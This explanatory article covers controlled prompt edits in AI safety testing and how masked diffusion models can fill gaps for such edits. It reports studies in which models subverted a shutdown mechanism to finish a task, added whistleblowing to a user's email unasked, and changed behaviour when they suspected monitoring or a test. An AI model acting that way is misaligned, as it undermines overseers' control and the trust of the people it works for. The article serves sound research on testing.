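# Infilling-based text generation as a tool for controlled edits in safety testing

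## What a controlled edit is and what it can show

A controlled edit changes one chosen feature of a text while trying to keep every other feature the same. In AI safety testing, the text is usually a prompt, and the aim is to learn which part of it makes a language model misbehave. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. Its prompt is everything it receives before it answers: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and often some emails or files. The tester changes one part of the prompt, runs the model many times on both versions, and compares how often it misbehaves. The model being tested is called the target model. If a second model writes the changed text, it is called the edit model.

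Testers need such edits because a single scenario usually contains several possible causes. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company whose files showed that its main client used the product for population surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. Ethical objections could explain this, but the same file also contained evidence of legal trouble and a risk to investors, and the prompt included a remark that people seldom checked the logs. The model cited many motives at once, so its own explanations did not settle which of these was the cause. The rate fell to zero when Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, and to 35% when they removed only the ethical content.

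The cause of a behaviour can determine how alarming it is. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a study of more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reports that several models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. One possible cause is a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests a more mundane cause for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. When the prompt stated that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. This result supports the more mundane explanation but does not prove it, because a firm instruction might also override a real drive for self-preservation.

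### The causal vocabulary

An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value instead of waiting for it to occur. Let T = 1 stand for a prompt with the feature and T = 0 for a prompt without it, and let Y be the outcome, say 1 if the target model breaks a rule and 0 if it does not. Y(1) is then the outcome that would follow with the feature present, and Y(0) the outcome that would follow with it absent. The average treatment effect, as Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) define it in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, is

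E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over the texts under study. In words, it is how much the outcome would change on average if the feature went from absent to present and nothing else changed.

In medicine, nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, who either takes the drug or does not. A tester of language models can observe both, because the same model can run on either version of a prompt as often as the budget allows. The difficulty is in getting the counterfactual text, which is the prompt as it would have been if only the feature being tested had differed. The tester has to write that text or have a model write it. Feder and colleagues give the example of a medical record, whose counterfactual is the record that would have existed if the patient had gone to a different hospital, with the same diagnosis but the other hospital's writing habits. That record was never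 written, so any version of it is an approximation.

A confounder is something that influences both the feature and the outcome. Suppose a tester only collects existing prompts and finds that models behave better when the prompt mentions an audit. Banks may be more likely than other firms both to mention audits and to write strict rules, which would make the type of firm a confounder. Editing removes this problem because the tester decides which prompts carry the audit notice. However, an edit can also introduce off-target changes, which are changes to anything besides the intended feature. The estimate then includes their effect on the target model as well as the effect the tester wanted to measure.

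Randomisation does not help with off-target changes. Causal inference also requires consistency, which means that the treatment must not have several hidden versions with different effects. Feder and colleagues give the example of an online forum that tests whether a female icon on a post changes the number of likes, when some of the icons are red and others blue. If colour affects the number of likes and nobody records it, even a perfectly randomised experiment gives an ambiguous result. An audit notice can be worded in many ways, and each wording is a version of the treatment.

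### An invented example: the audit line

Suppose a customer-service model has a rule against issuing refunds above a fixed sum. A tester runs it 200 times on a request that encourages it to break the rule, and it breaks the rule in 40 runs. The tester then adds "This session will be audited" to the system prompt and runs the model another 200 times. This time it breaks the rule in 22 runs.

The rates are 20% without the line and 11% with it, so the estimated effect is −9 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

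√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 200) ≈ 0.036

The 95% interval for the reduction (1.96 standard errors to either side) is about 2 to 16 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But all 400 runs share one scenario, so this is the effect in that scenario. Estimating the average effect across scenarios would require many different prompts.

The interval accounts only for random variation between runs. The added line also made the prompt longer and more formal. It may have emphasized that rules matter, or made the prompt look like a test. Ten times as many runs would narrow the interval to about 7 to 11 points but would not rule out any of these explanations.

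A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a serious rival explanation for a change in its behavior. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, placed different notes before the same harmful requests in six languages and measured how often four models refused. Compared with no note, a note that the conversation was logged for service quality raised refusals by 2.5 points, a note that a safety team would review the logs raised them by 7.1, and an open statement that this was a scored safety test raised them by 13.8. The safety-team note never used the word "test" or "evaluation". The study measured refusals of harmful requests, not adherence to a refund rule, and its models were open-weight ones with no more than 72 billion parameters. Still, the two notes about logging had clearly different effects, even though a hurried tester might class both as "monitoring".

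A real edit resembling the audit line had a similar effect. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute varied whether the prompt implied that a person would review the model's actions. For example, a user might ask the model to email her at the end so that she could check the work. This also changed how often the Claude 4.5 models wrote, unprompted, that they might be in a test.

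A tighter edit replaces a line instead of adding one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses pairs of system prompts in which one version states that all interactions undergo a safety audit before delivery and the other that they reach the user unfiltered. Persona, role and framing stay the same, and each version has eight phrasings. This removes most of the difference in length and makes the result less dependent on one choice of words. However, it compares an audit with an explicit absence of one, whereas the invented tester compared an audit with no mention of one. The word "unfiltered" may itself encourage a model to act with less restraint. A third version, with a neutral sentence of about the same length, would show which of the two lines changes the behaviour.

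### Ways to make an edit

The simplest edit is deletion, in which the tester cuts the words that carry the feature or replaces them with a blank symbol. Deletion takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it can leave the text shorter, ungrammatical or unlike the target model's usual input.

In hand-writing, a person composes the changed version. The result is typically fluent and accurate, according to Feder and colleagues, but relatively expensive.

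In left-to-right rewriting, an ordinary language model receives the whole text and an instruction such as "make this negative and change nothing else", then writes the text out again, generating each token from the ones before it. The new version usually reads well, but any sentence can change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found in *RATE* that the model also corrected typing errors it had not been asked to fix.

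Token-gradient search picks token swaps that raise a chosen score, using the target model's gradients to estimate how each swap would change that score. It is good at finding edits with a strong effect, but the text it produces may be hard to read.

Infilling removes a span of text and has a model fill the gap using the words on both sides, which stay unchanged. Masked diffusion models start with the gap masked and fill it over several steps, using the whole text each time.

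### What makes an edit a good test

With any method, how much an edit can show depends on whether it changed the intended feature, whether it left the rest of the text unchanged, whether the edited text is plausible, and whether the tester chose the edit independently of the outcome.

Testers need a clear definition of the intended feature to check whether an edit changed it. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning American English into British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but "congress" should become "parliament" only if the feature is the whole national setting rather than just spelling. A human reader or a separate classifier also has to do the check, independently of the target model's behaviour. Otherwise, a tester who sees no change in that behaviour cannot tell whether the feature has no effect or the edit failed. Aditya and Gerson found that prompt changes were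 by far their most effective way to verify a hypothesis, but their main caveat was that it was difficult to determine what a given change had really changed.

Keeping the rest fixed is harder still, because nobody can list everything else in a text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, divide a text into the focal part, which carries the feature, and the non-focal part, which is all the remaining language. The isolated effect is the effect of the focal part alone, with the same spread of non-focal language on both sides of the comparison. When researchers work with existing texts they have to approximate the non-focal part, for instance by a list of word categories, and whatever the approximation leaves out can bias the result. Lin and colleagues put a ceiling on that bias:

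|bias| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

Here σ measures how badly the approximation predicts the outcome. The term ν grows when the approximation almost reveals whether the feature is present, because few comparable texts then remain. C_Y and C_D are the researcher's assumptions about how much the omitted language matters. A richer description of the text lowers σ but tends to raise ν. A controlled edit avoids this trade-off if it is done carefully, because both versions then share the same non-focal language by construction.

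*Text-Transport* (2023) estimates what it calls the natural effect, the joint effect of a feature and whatever normally comes with it. This is sometimes a better target than the isolated effect. The paper's example is optimism, which nearly always appears with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism without the emotion is difficult to interpret. Similarly, if real audit notices almost always come in formal prompts, the natural effect better predicts behaviour in use, though a tester still needs the isolated effect to identify the cause.

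Plausibility matters because a target model may react to the damage in a text rather than to the missing feature. If an edit leaves half a sentence behind and the misbehaviour stops, the broken text may have kept the model from following the task at all. Replacing keywords from a fixed list carries the same risk, since it cannot guarantee fluent text. Gibberish is acceptable when the goal is only to find out whether any input can break a safeguard, but a claim about ordinary use has to be tested on text that resembles what people ordinarily write.

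Independence from the outcome is the easiest of the four to violate without noticing. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) shows that analysts who use the same documents to discover a feature and to estimate its effect can mistake noise for a robust finding. Suppose a tester tries adding twenty different lines, each with its own comparison runs, and none has any effect. The chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Egami and colleagues recommend using one part of the sample for discovery and the other for estimation.

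Safety testers are prone to a version of this error that Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. A tester writes a scenario that threatens the model with replacement, sees no misbehaviour, and adjusts the scenario until some appears. The tester then removes the threat, and the misbehaviour drops. Some drop was to be expected anyway, because the tester had tuned the rest of the scenario to produce misbehaviour with the threat in place.

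### Average effects and edits that flip an outcome

A tester can edit prompts to answer both "What is the average effect of this feature?" and "Which change would flip this outcome?" *Causality and Statistical Learning* (Gelman, 2010) separates forward questions, which ask what would happen if we did X, from reverse questions, which ask what caused Y. The tester's first question is a forward one and the second is a reverse one. A tester with a misbehaving model starts from a reverse question. Forward questions have an agreed mathematical form. Reverse questions are often more interesting, but Gelman thinks people usually end up answering them through a series of forward ones.

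One way to use controlled edits is to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a model's behavior. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) do this in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. Because the same prompt can produce different outputs, they run it several times, score the outputs with a classifier and set a threshold. They then replace individual words with underscores, then combinations of words, and keep every minimal set that brings the score below the threshold.

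Whether a line counts as a flip depends heavily on the threshold. In the invented audit example, the line has an average effect of 9 points, and it counts as a flip if the threshold for rule-breaking is 15% but not if it is 10%.

Hiding different words can also flip the same result. In one example, the prompt was a news headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate. The model OLMo continued it with an article that the classifier labelled right-leaning in 8 of 10 runs. Hiding "Trump" reduced this to 0 of 10, but so did hiding "accusation", and hiding "to" reduced it to 1 of 10. The word "to" probably doesn't carry a political leaning. With only ten runs per version and many words to try, some of these flips may be noise, and others may occur because hiding a word damages the sentence.

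An average effect can also mislead, because it depends on what else is in the prompts. In the fundraising scenario, moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by default, but it notably reduced whistleblowing once Aditya and Gerson had removed several stronger motives. A tester who made only the first comparison would have wrongly concluded that the country had no effect.

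The two methods work best in sequence, with candidates found by the search and then tested on fresh prompts. Goethals and colleagues did part of this. They took the twenty words most overrepresented in their explanations and picked 100 new headlines containing many of them. OLMo's continuations leaned right 49.8% of the time, against 38.3% for random headlines, but that gap could reflect the headlines' topics as much as the words. When they replaced the twenty words with synonyms in the same 100 headlines, changing "lawsuit" to "legal case", for example, the share fell to 31.4%. The second comparison is better evidence that wording matters, because the topics stayed much the same.

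## How masked diffusion models fill a gap in a text

Most language models learn only to continue a text, so researchers have had to train infilling separately, and they have done so in several ways.

### From BERT to masked diffusion

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to fill in blanks in text. Its developers picked about 15% of the tokens in each text, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the model to predict the originals from the tokens on both sides. BERT became a standard tool for classifying and searching text, but it was poor at generating text because it had been trained on texts with a few blanks and had not learned to produce a whole passage from blanks alone.

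In 2019, Google researchers trained another model, T5, by removing whole spans of text instead of single tokens. One half of T5 reads the damaged text in both directions, and the other half writes the missing spans from left to right. In 2022, OpenAI researchers described fill-in-the-middle training, which lets ordinary left-to-right models fill gaps too. Developers cut a training document into a beginning, a middle and an end, then move the middle to the back and put markers between the pieces. The model still writes each token from the ones before it, but it has already read the end when it writes the middle.

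Masked diffusion models are trained on the same exercise as BERT, filling in hidden words, but the amount of hidden text varies from almost nothing to everything. In 2024, *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* showed that the training objective is a mixture of BERT-style losses. The word "diffusion" comes from image generators, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. In masked diffusion, the masks are the noise. In 2025, *Large Language Diffusion Models* introduced LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way from scratch, which was competitive with Meta's left-to-right LLaMA3 8B.

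### How the model learns and how it fills

In each round of training, the program draws a masking level t at random between 0 and 1. It then replaces each token with the mask symbol with probability t, independently of the others. A 200-token text loses about 20 tokens at t = 0.1 and about 180 at t = 0.9. The model reads the remaining tokens on both sides of every mask and, for each masked position, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

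*MindRec* (2025), which applies LLaDA to recommendation, writes out the loss that training tries to lower:

L(θ) = −E[ (1/t) · Σᵢ 1[xₜⁱ = M] · log p_θ(x₀ⁱ | xₜ) ]

x₀ is the original text, xₜ is the masked version, M is the mask symbol, and i runs over the positions in the text. The term 1[xₜⁱ = M] equals 1 at masked positions and 0 elsewhere, so copying visible tokens does not lower the loss. The remaining part is the cross-entropy, which is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

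The factor 1/t balances the masking levels. In the 200-token text, t = 0.1 gives about 20 terms, each multiplied by 10, while t = 0.9 gives about 180 terms, each multiplied by about 1.1. Both totals are about 200 times the average error per masked token. *LLaDA-V* (2025), which describes a version of LLaDA that also handles images, states that this weighting also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the upper limit on how improbable real text is under the model, which makes the model a true generative model of text as well as a predictor of masked tokens.

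Generation runs the process backwards, from t = 1, where every position is masked, to t = 0. In a step from level t to a lower level s, each masked position stays masked with probability s/t and otherwise receives a token from the model's prediction. With four equal steps, the probabilities of staying masked are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, so each step fills about a quarter of the positions.

Most systems use a rule, rather than chance, to choose which positions to fill at each step. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model predicts all the masked positions at once. The sampler, which is the program that runs the model, keeps the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, up to a limit for that step, and masks the others again. The model then predicts again, with the newly kept tokens as part of its input.

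Infilling uses the same loop without changing the model. The tester masks only the gap and leaves the text before and after it as ordinary tokens. The sampler writes only to masked positions, so the surrounding text stays unchanged.

In the customer-service prompt, the tester masks the six tokens of "This session will be audited." (five words and a full stop) and leaves the refund rule after it unchanged. On the first pass, the model may predict only the full stop with high confidence, so the sampler keeps that token. The sampler may keep "Always" on the second pass, then "polite", and so on until the gap reads "Always be polite and helpful." This removes the audit notice without moving the refund rule or changing the prompt's length in tokens.

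But the new sentence adds a request for politeness, which might also affect refunds. Holding the surrounding text fixed prevents off-target changes only outside the gap. The model also picks words that are likely in that place, without any information about which feature the tester wanted to change. If a later line of the prompt mentioned "the audit team", the most likely filling might well be another audit notice. The tester has to steer the filling, for instance by sampling many fillings and discarding those that still mention audits, or by using a model trained to make edits.

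### What a left-to-right model can do with the same gap

A left-to-right model learns p(next | left), the probability of the next token given the tokens before it. An infilling model needs p(gap | left, right). The rules of probability connect the two:

p(gap | left, right) = p(gap | left) · p(right | left, gap) / p(right | left)

A left-to-right model can compute both terms in the numerator for any given filling, so it can be used to compare how well two fillings suit the text. But finding the best filling would take a great deal of computation, because a six-token gap has 10³⁰ possible fillings with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If the model just continues from the text on the left, it ignores the second term, and its filling may clash with what follows.

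Masked diffusion models have the opposite difficulty. *Conditional Inference Mismatch in Structured Diffusion Language Models*, from ICML 2026, points out that they learn from texts in which later words are often visible, and that their predictions are less uncertain in that setting than when they see only the beginning. To predict properly from the beginning alone, they would have to average over exponentially many possible continuations. This is a disadvantage when they are used as chatbots, which have only a prompt to work from. But a tester who edits the middle of a finished prompt gives the model text on both sides of the gap, which is the setting where it does best.

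There are two ways to get a left-to-right model to fill a gap. One is the fill-in-the-middle training described above. The other is to show an instruction-following model the whole text with the gap marked, ask it for only the missing words, and have a program insert them. In both cases the model does not rewrite the surrounding text, so it cannot make unrequested corrections there like those described in Reber and colleagues' *RATE*.

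Keeping the surrounding text fixed is an advantage of infilling in general, and masked diffusion is one way to infill. Masked diffusion adds the ability to fill scattered gaps together, adapting each filling to the others, and to choose the words inside a gap in any order. Both abilities could help when one feature appears in several places, such as a name and the pronouns that refer to it.

### Errors from filling several tokens at once

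Suppose a sentence has a two-token gap that should read "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. A perfect model gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" one half each in the second. If the sampler fills both positions in the same step, it draws each token independently, so "New York", "Los Angeles", "New Angeles" and "Los York" are equally likely, and the pair is invalid half the time.

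*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt whose answer is either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", where parallel filling makes "Harry Wars" the most likely result. Each token's individual probability is correct, but multiplying them treats the two tokens as independent, so a better model would make the same mistake.

Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, put a number on the damage. For tokens Y filled in one step, given the visible text X, the gap between the true distribution and the model's distribution (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is at least

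C(Y | X) = Σᵢ H(yᵢ | X) − H(Y | X)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty measured in bits. In the city example each position has 1 bit of uncertainty when taken alone, and the pair together also has 1 bit, because the first word settles the second. So C = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Kang and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable error falls or stays level as the number of steps grows, and that the bound reaches zero when the sampler fills one token at a time. After "New" is in place, the model gives "York" a probability of 1.

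One of the test tasks used by Kang and colleagues resembles a controlled edit. The model has to copy a list but replace exactly one item, chosen at random, with the letter F. In a list of ten, each position is 90% likely to keep its item, so a sampler that fills all ten positions at once with the most likely token copies the list unchanged. If it instead samples each token from its predicted probabilities, it may replace two items or none, and in long lists it makes exactly one replacement only about 37% of the time. A sampler that fills two positions per step with the most likely tokens succeeds half the time. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5 on the task, and its accuracies matched those they had calculated.

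Several methods reduce these errors while keeping some of the speed. *DAPD* (2026), for example, estimates which masked tokens depend on one another and fills together only those that are roughly independent. A tester can usually do without such methods. Parallel filling exists to make chatbots fast, but filling a ten-token gap one token at a time takes only ten passes through the model, so a few hundred edits take little compute.

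Early mistakes remain a problem even when the model fills one token at a time. In standard masked diffusion, a word that has replaced a mask is "locked in", as Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* puts it, even if later words make it a bad choice. LLaDA2.1, a 2026 successor to LLaDA, lets the sampler swap a placed token for another when the model is confident enough in the replacement. Yao shows that a bad token can still survive when no single alternative is likely enough. In the sentence "He felt very purple", LLaDA2.1-mini gave "purple" a probability of only 0.00002, but the word stayed because the best alternatives, "sad" and "happy", had probabilities of 0.12 and 0.11, far below the 0.5 threshold for a swap. Yao instead masks the doubtful token again so that the model can retry it later. On a Chinese mathematics benchmark, this repaired 59.4% of the cases in which sound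 reasoning had ended in a garbled answer.

A sampler that self-corrects in this way could also revise unlikely tokens outside the gap, so the edit, like a full rewrite, could change text that the tester meant to keep fixed. LLaDA2.1 prevents this for prompts by marking their positions as non-editable, and a tester would have to do the same for everything outside the gap.

### The length of the gap

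A masked diffusion model needs a set number of masks before it starts. A left-to-right model can stop when the text is complete, but a masked model has to put a token in each position it is given. Liu, Yang and Su (2026), in *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly*, measured how much the number of masks matters on a benchmark where one line is missing from a short Python program and the filled program has to pass its tests.

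The base version of LLaDA passed 22.4% of the time with a gap of 4 tokens, 51.4% with 8, 55.8% with 16 and 48.4% with 32. When Liu and colleagues gave each gap the length of the real missing line, 9.5 tokens on average, it passed 87.6% of the time. Two other diffusion models, both specialised in code, showed nearly the same pattern. A gap that is too short cuts the line off, while one that is too long makes the model generate extra code to fill the space, which in one example led to a division by zero.

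The model does have some sense of the right length. Before it fills anything, it already has a first guess for every mask, and one can average its confidence in those guesses:

Φ(L) = (1/L) · Σⱼ maxᵥ pⱼ(v)

where L is the number of masks, j runs over the masked positions, and pⱼ(v) is the probability of token v at position j. This average has a local peak near the true length. The peak is easy to miss, because confidence also falls as gaps get longer whatever the text. Liu and colleagues fitted a curve B(L) to that general decline on 100 examples and divided by it, which made the peak stand out. Their method, CAL, starts from a guessed length, tries longer and shorter gaps, and keeps the length with the highest value of Φ(L)/B(L). Each trial takes a single pass through the model, and the search took about 14 trials on average.

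CAL raised LLaDA's average score over the four starting lengths from 44.8% to 65.5%. The gain was much larger with a starting length of 4 tokens (22.7% to 70.4%) than with 32 (49.0% to 52.6%). When several lines were missing, the average rose from 15.4% to 24.3%. For gaps of two to eight tokens in ordinary prose (stories, abstracts and reviews), measures of overlap with the original wording improved by at most 10%.

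The "true length" is less useful for editing prompts than for the benchmark, which scores the model on restoring the original line. A controlled edit replaces a sentence with a different one, which has no original to match and may naturally be longer or shorter. A tester can keep the number of tokens equal, which rules out length as an explanation for any change in behaviour but risks a cramped or padded sentence. Or the tester can try several lengths and accept that the two prompts will differ slightly in size. Models with fill-in-the-middle training mostly avoid this choice because they learn to stop where the text rejoins.

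### Chat training and the ability to infill prompts

Safety testers most want to edit prompts, but the way developers train masked diffusion models makes the models weaker at filling gaps in prompts. During pre-training, developers hide tokens anywhere in a text. During supervised fine-tuning, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, they usually hide tokens only in the response. The model then learns to recover a response given an unmasked prompt, but gets no further practice at recovering a prompt.

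Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, tested what this does to LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-v0-Instruct-7B, two public models fine-tuned in that way. They began with GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They placed 128 masks before the question, had the model fill them using 16 solved examples, and used the result as a prompt. LLaDA filled most of the space with end-of-text symbols. LLaDA's accuracy was 69.8% in the paper's table and 64.8% in the paper's text, compared with 73.1% when it was given just the 16 examples. Dream's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 54.3%.

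The remedy was to fine-tune the models with masks in both prompts and responses. The loss is still the cross-entropy over masked tokens, but averaged over masks anywhere in the sequence instead of only in the response. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi trained models this way on 95,000 examples in which a model grades a piece of writing, and compared them with models trained on the same data with masks only in the responses.

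They then tested the models as graders. They took a long grading prompt, masked its task description and its scoring rubric, and gave the model a few examples complete with the correct grades. The model filled in the masked parts several times. They tried each version on the examples and used the best one for the whole test. The measure is the Spearman correlation between the model's grades and human grades, which is 1 when both rank the answers identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On BigGen-Bench, a set of 2,780 varied grading tasks, LLaDA gave these results:

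| Further fine-tuning | Correlation with human grades | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (public model) | 0.078 | 7.40 |
| Masks in responses only | 0.406 | 7.14 |
| Masks in prompts and responses | 0.548 | 3.73 |
| Prompts and responses, then responses only | 0.525 | 3.78 |

Perplexity measures how surprising the model finds the grading prompts with their correct answers, and lower is better. Masking the prompts roughly halved it.

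Prompt masking accounts for 0.14 of the improvement in correlation between the first and third rows, and response-only training on the same examples accounts for the other 0.33. On SummEval, a set of graded summaries, it is unclear which of the two methods did better because the paper's text and table disagree. The text gives 0.477 for response-only masking and 0.490 for full masking, while the table gives 0.504 and 0.465. Full masking followed by a response-only stage did best, at 0.535 in both the text and the table, compared with 0.507 for the same model with the original hand-written prompt.

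The apparent general skill may also be partly memory of one template. The training examples all used the grading prompt that the main tests later masked, and one infilled version reproduces that prompt's instructions almost word for word. On a different template, written by Claude, training with full masking raised perplexity from 9.18 to 12.10. Infilling that template gave a correlation of 0.345, far better than the 0.058 after response-only training but below the 0.404 that the fully masked model reached with the template unchanged.

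HoVer gives better evidence of a general skill because its prompts look nothing like the grading prompts. In this task, the model looks up documents and decides whether they support a claim. With infilled prompts, LLaDA's verdicts were 43.5% accurate for the public model, 50.3% after response-only training, 55.0% after full masking and 60.4% after both stages.

None of these experiments was about controlled edits. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi wanted prompts that work well, so they kept whichever filling scored best. A tester who did the same would be choosing edits by their outcome. The fillings also changed the meaning of the text. In one rubric, the model replaced descriptions ranging from "Very poor overall" to "Excellent overall" with "Score of 1.0", "Score of 1.2", "Score of 1.8", "Score of 4.8" and "Score of 5.0". This made the grades agree better with human ones, apparently because it encouraged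 decimal scores, but it also removed every description of quality from the rubric.

A later experiment in the same paper is closer to what a tester does. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi took grading prompts that an automatic optimiser had written for Prometheus 8x7B, a left-to-right model. LLaDA then moved along each prompt, masking and refilling eight tokens at a time and leaving the rest unchanged. The correlation between Prometheus's grades and human grades rose from 0.447 to 0.490. Small local changes by a masked diffusion model can therefore shift the behaviour of a different, larger model, although here too the procedure selected the best-scoring version.

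The study by Liu and colleagues complicates the claim that response-only training made LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the public model, fill its gap with end-of-text symbols. In their tests, the same model filled missing lines of code slightly better than the base model did, averaging 49.7% over the four fixed lengths against 44.8%. Code may be easier to fill than instructions. Their gaps also had at most 32 masks, whereas the mathematics test had 128 with no text to their left. End-of-text symbols are a natural way to fill space the model has no words for, so part of that failure may come from the gap-length problem. Neither study separates the two explanations. A tester can check a model directly by masking short sentences in the prompts to be tested and reading what it fills in.

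### The models in late 2026

Diffusion language models have improved quickly, mostly because companies want their speed. Mercury 3, which Inception released in October 2026, writes more than 1,000 tokens a second. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reports that on Inception's benchmarks the model beat small models from the leading laboratories, such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, while running four to eight times faster. Modern language models are still mostly autoregressive, however, as Dieleman (2026) notes in *Continuous diffusion language models*.

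Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026 with open weights, shows how far the newest designs have moved from LLaDA. It has about 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. Google DeepMind made it by retraining Gemma 4, an ordinary left-to-right model, to write in blocks of 256 tokens.

DiffusionGemma is not strictly a masked diffusion model, because its noise consists of random tokens rather than masks. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) says that each block starts as 256 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. At every step the model predicts the whole block, and the sampler accepts predictions from most to least certain until their total uncertainty reaches a small limit. It replaces all the other positions with fresh random tokens. Even an accepted token can change at a later step, so early choices are not locked in. Because of the limit,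 the sampler rarely accepts two uncertain tokens together, which reduces errors such as "New Angeles", a mix of "New York" and "Los Angeles". A block takes about 12 steps on average, or roughly 20 tokens per step.

In *DiffusionGemma*, Google's launch announcement, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) write that the model's overall output quality is lower than that of standard Gemma 4, which they recommend where quality matters most. In the technical report, DiffusionGemma scores 73.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Gemma 4 scores 82.3%. On the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, the scores are 69.1% and 88.3%. The two models score almost the same on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output, at 97.4% and 98.7%. DiffusionGemma can also write from left to right, and in that mode it scores 84.2% on AIME, so the loss on that test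 comes mostly from generating by diffusion and less from the retraining.

O'Donoghue and Flennerhag list in-line editing and code infilling among the uses that suit DiffusionGemma, though their report's benchmark table contains no infilling test. Two features of its design make it awkward for controlled edits. First, it uses random tokens instead of masks to fill blank positions, and because these look like any other tokens, it has to infer which ones are noise. To hold the surrounding text fixed, a tester's program would have to put the original tokens back after each step. Second, the model sees only the current block and the text before it, so any context to the right of a gap would have to fit into the same 256-token block, and prompts in agent tests often run to thousands of tokens.

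Like Google's DiffusionGemma, LLaDA2.1 writes text block by block. Its blocks are typically 32 tokens long, and Yao notes that no block can use information from a later one. Fewer models use random-token noise. *One Block Ahead* (2026), a study of faster sampling, calls DiffusionGemma the only diffusion language model its authors know of that combines this noise with block-by-block writing.

The original LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, reads the entire text in both directions at every step. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains that this makes it slow, because it can't reuse earlier computation. But filling a gap in the middle of a long prompt requires reading this way, so the original LLaDA may serve a tester better than its faster successors. The natural alternative is a much stronger left-to-right model that sees the whole prompt and returns only the missing words.

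## Input marginalisation, which replaces single words with a masked model's guesses

Researchers were using masked models to edit text for tests several years before LLaDA. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, used BERT to find which words a text classifier relies on. A classifier sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative movie reviews, and gives each category a probability. Feature attribution scores each word by how much it contributes to that probability. The simplest method, leave-one-out deletion, removes the word, runs the classifier again and measures how far the probability falls. A safety tester does much the same with a prompt, although the feature is usually longer than a word.

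### The case against deleting words

Kim and colleagues objected that removing a word produces text unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Most methods at the time replaced the word with a padding symbol, which does not occur mid-sentence in ordinary text. Classifiers tend to be less confident about unfamiliar input, whatever its meaning. In one example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding symbol lowered the probability to 0.890. The comma has almost no bearing on whether the review is positive, so the drop probably reflects the damage to the sentence.

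Their remedy, input marginalisation, masks the word and asks BERT how likely every other word is in its place. The classifier then reads the sentence with each candidate w in the gap, and the results are averaged using BERT's probabilities as weights:

E = Σ_w p(w | rest of the text) · f(text with w in the gap)

Here f is the classifier's probability for the category in question. With "a" in place of the comma, f is 0.977, and with "not" it is 0.457. BERT gives both words low probabilities (0.009 and 0.002), so neither affects the average much.

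The attribution is the difference in log-odds between the original text x and this average:

a = log₂[f(x) / (1 − f(x))] − log₂[E / (1 − E)]

A score of 1 means that averaging over the word halves the odds. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, but Kim and colleagues found that skipping every candidate with a probability below 0.00001 left an average of 791 per word and gave almost identical scores.

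To test the method, they took 700 movie-review sentences and replaced the highest-scoring words one at a time with words from BERT, until they had changed 20% of each sentence. If a method has found the right words, the classifier's confidence drops quickly, so the area under the confidence curve is small. The area was 0.4972 for input marginalisation, 0.5284 for the padding symbol and 0.5170 for a symbol that stands for unknown words. They did not try deleting the word and closing the gap.

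### Measures that favour their own kind of edit

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, added that comparison. They used BERT-based classifiers and three datasets: SST-2, which contains movie reviews; e-SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither; and MultiRC, which asks questions about passages of roughly 300 tokens. They reproduced the earlier result on SST-2, then measured the same attributions a second way, by deleting the top-scoring words instead of replacing them. Lower areas are better:

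| Dataset and measure | Input marginalisation | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, deleting words | 0.4732 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2, replacing words with BERT's | 0.4922 | 0.5065 |
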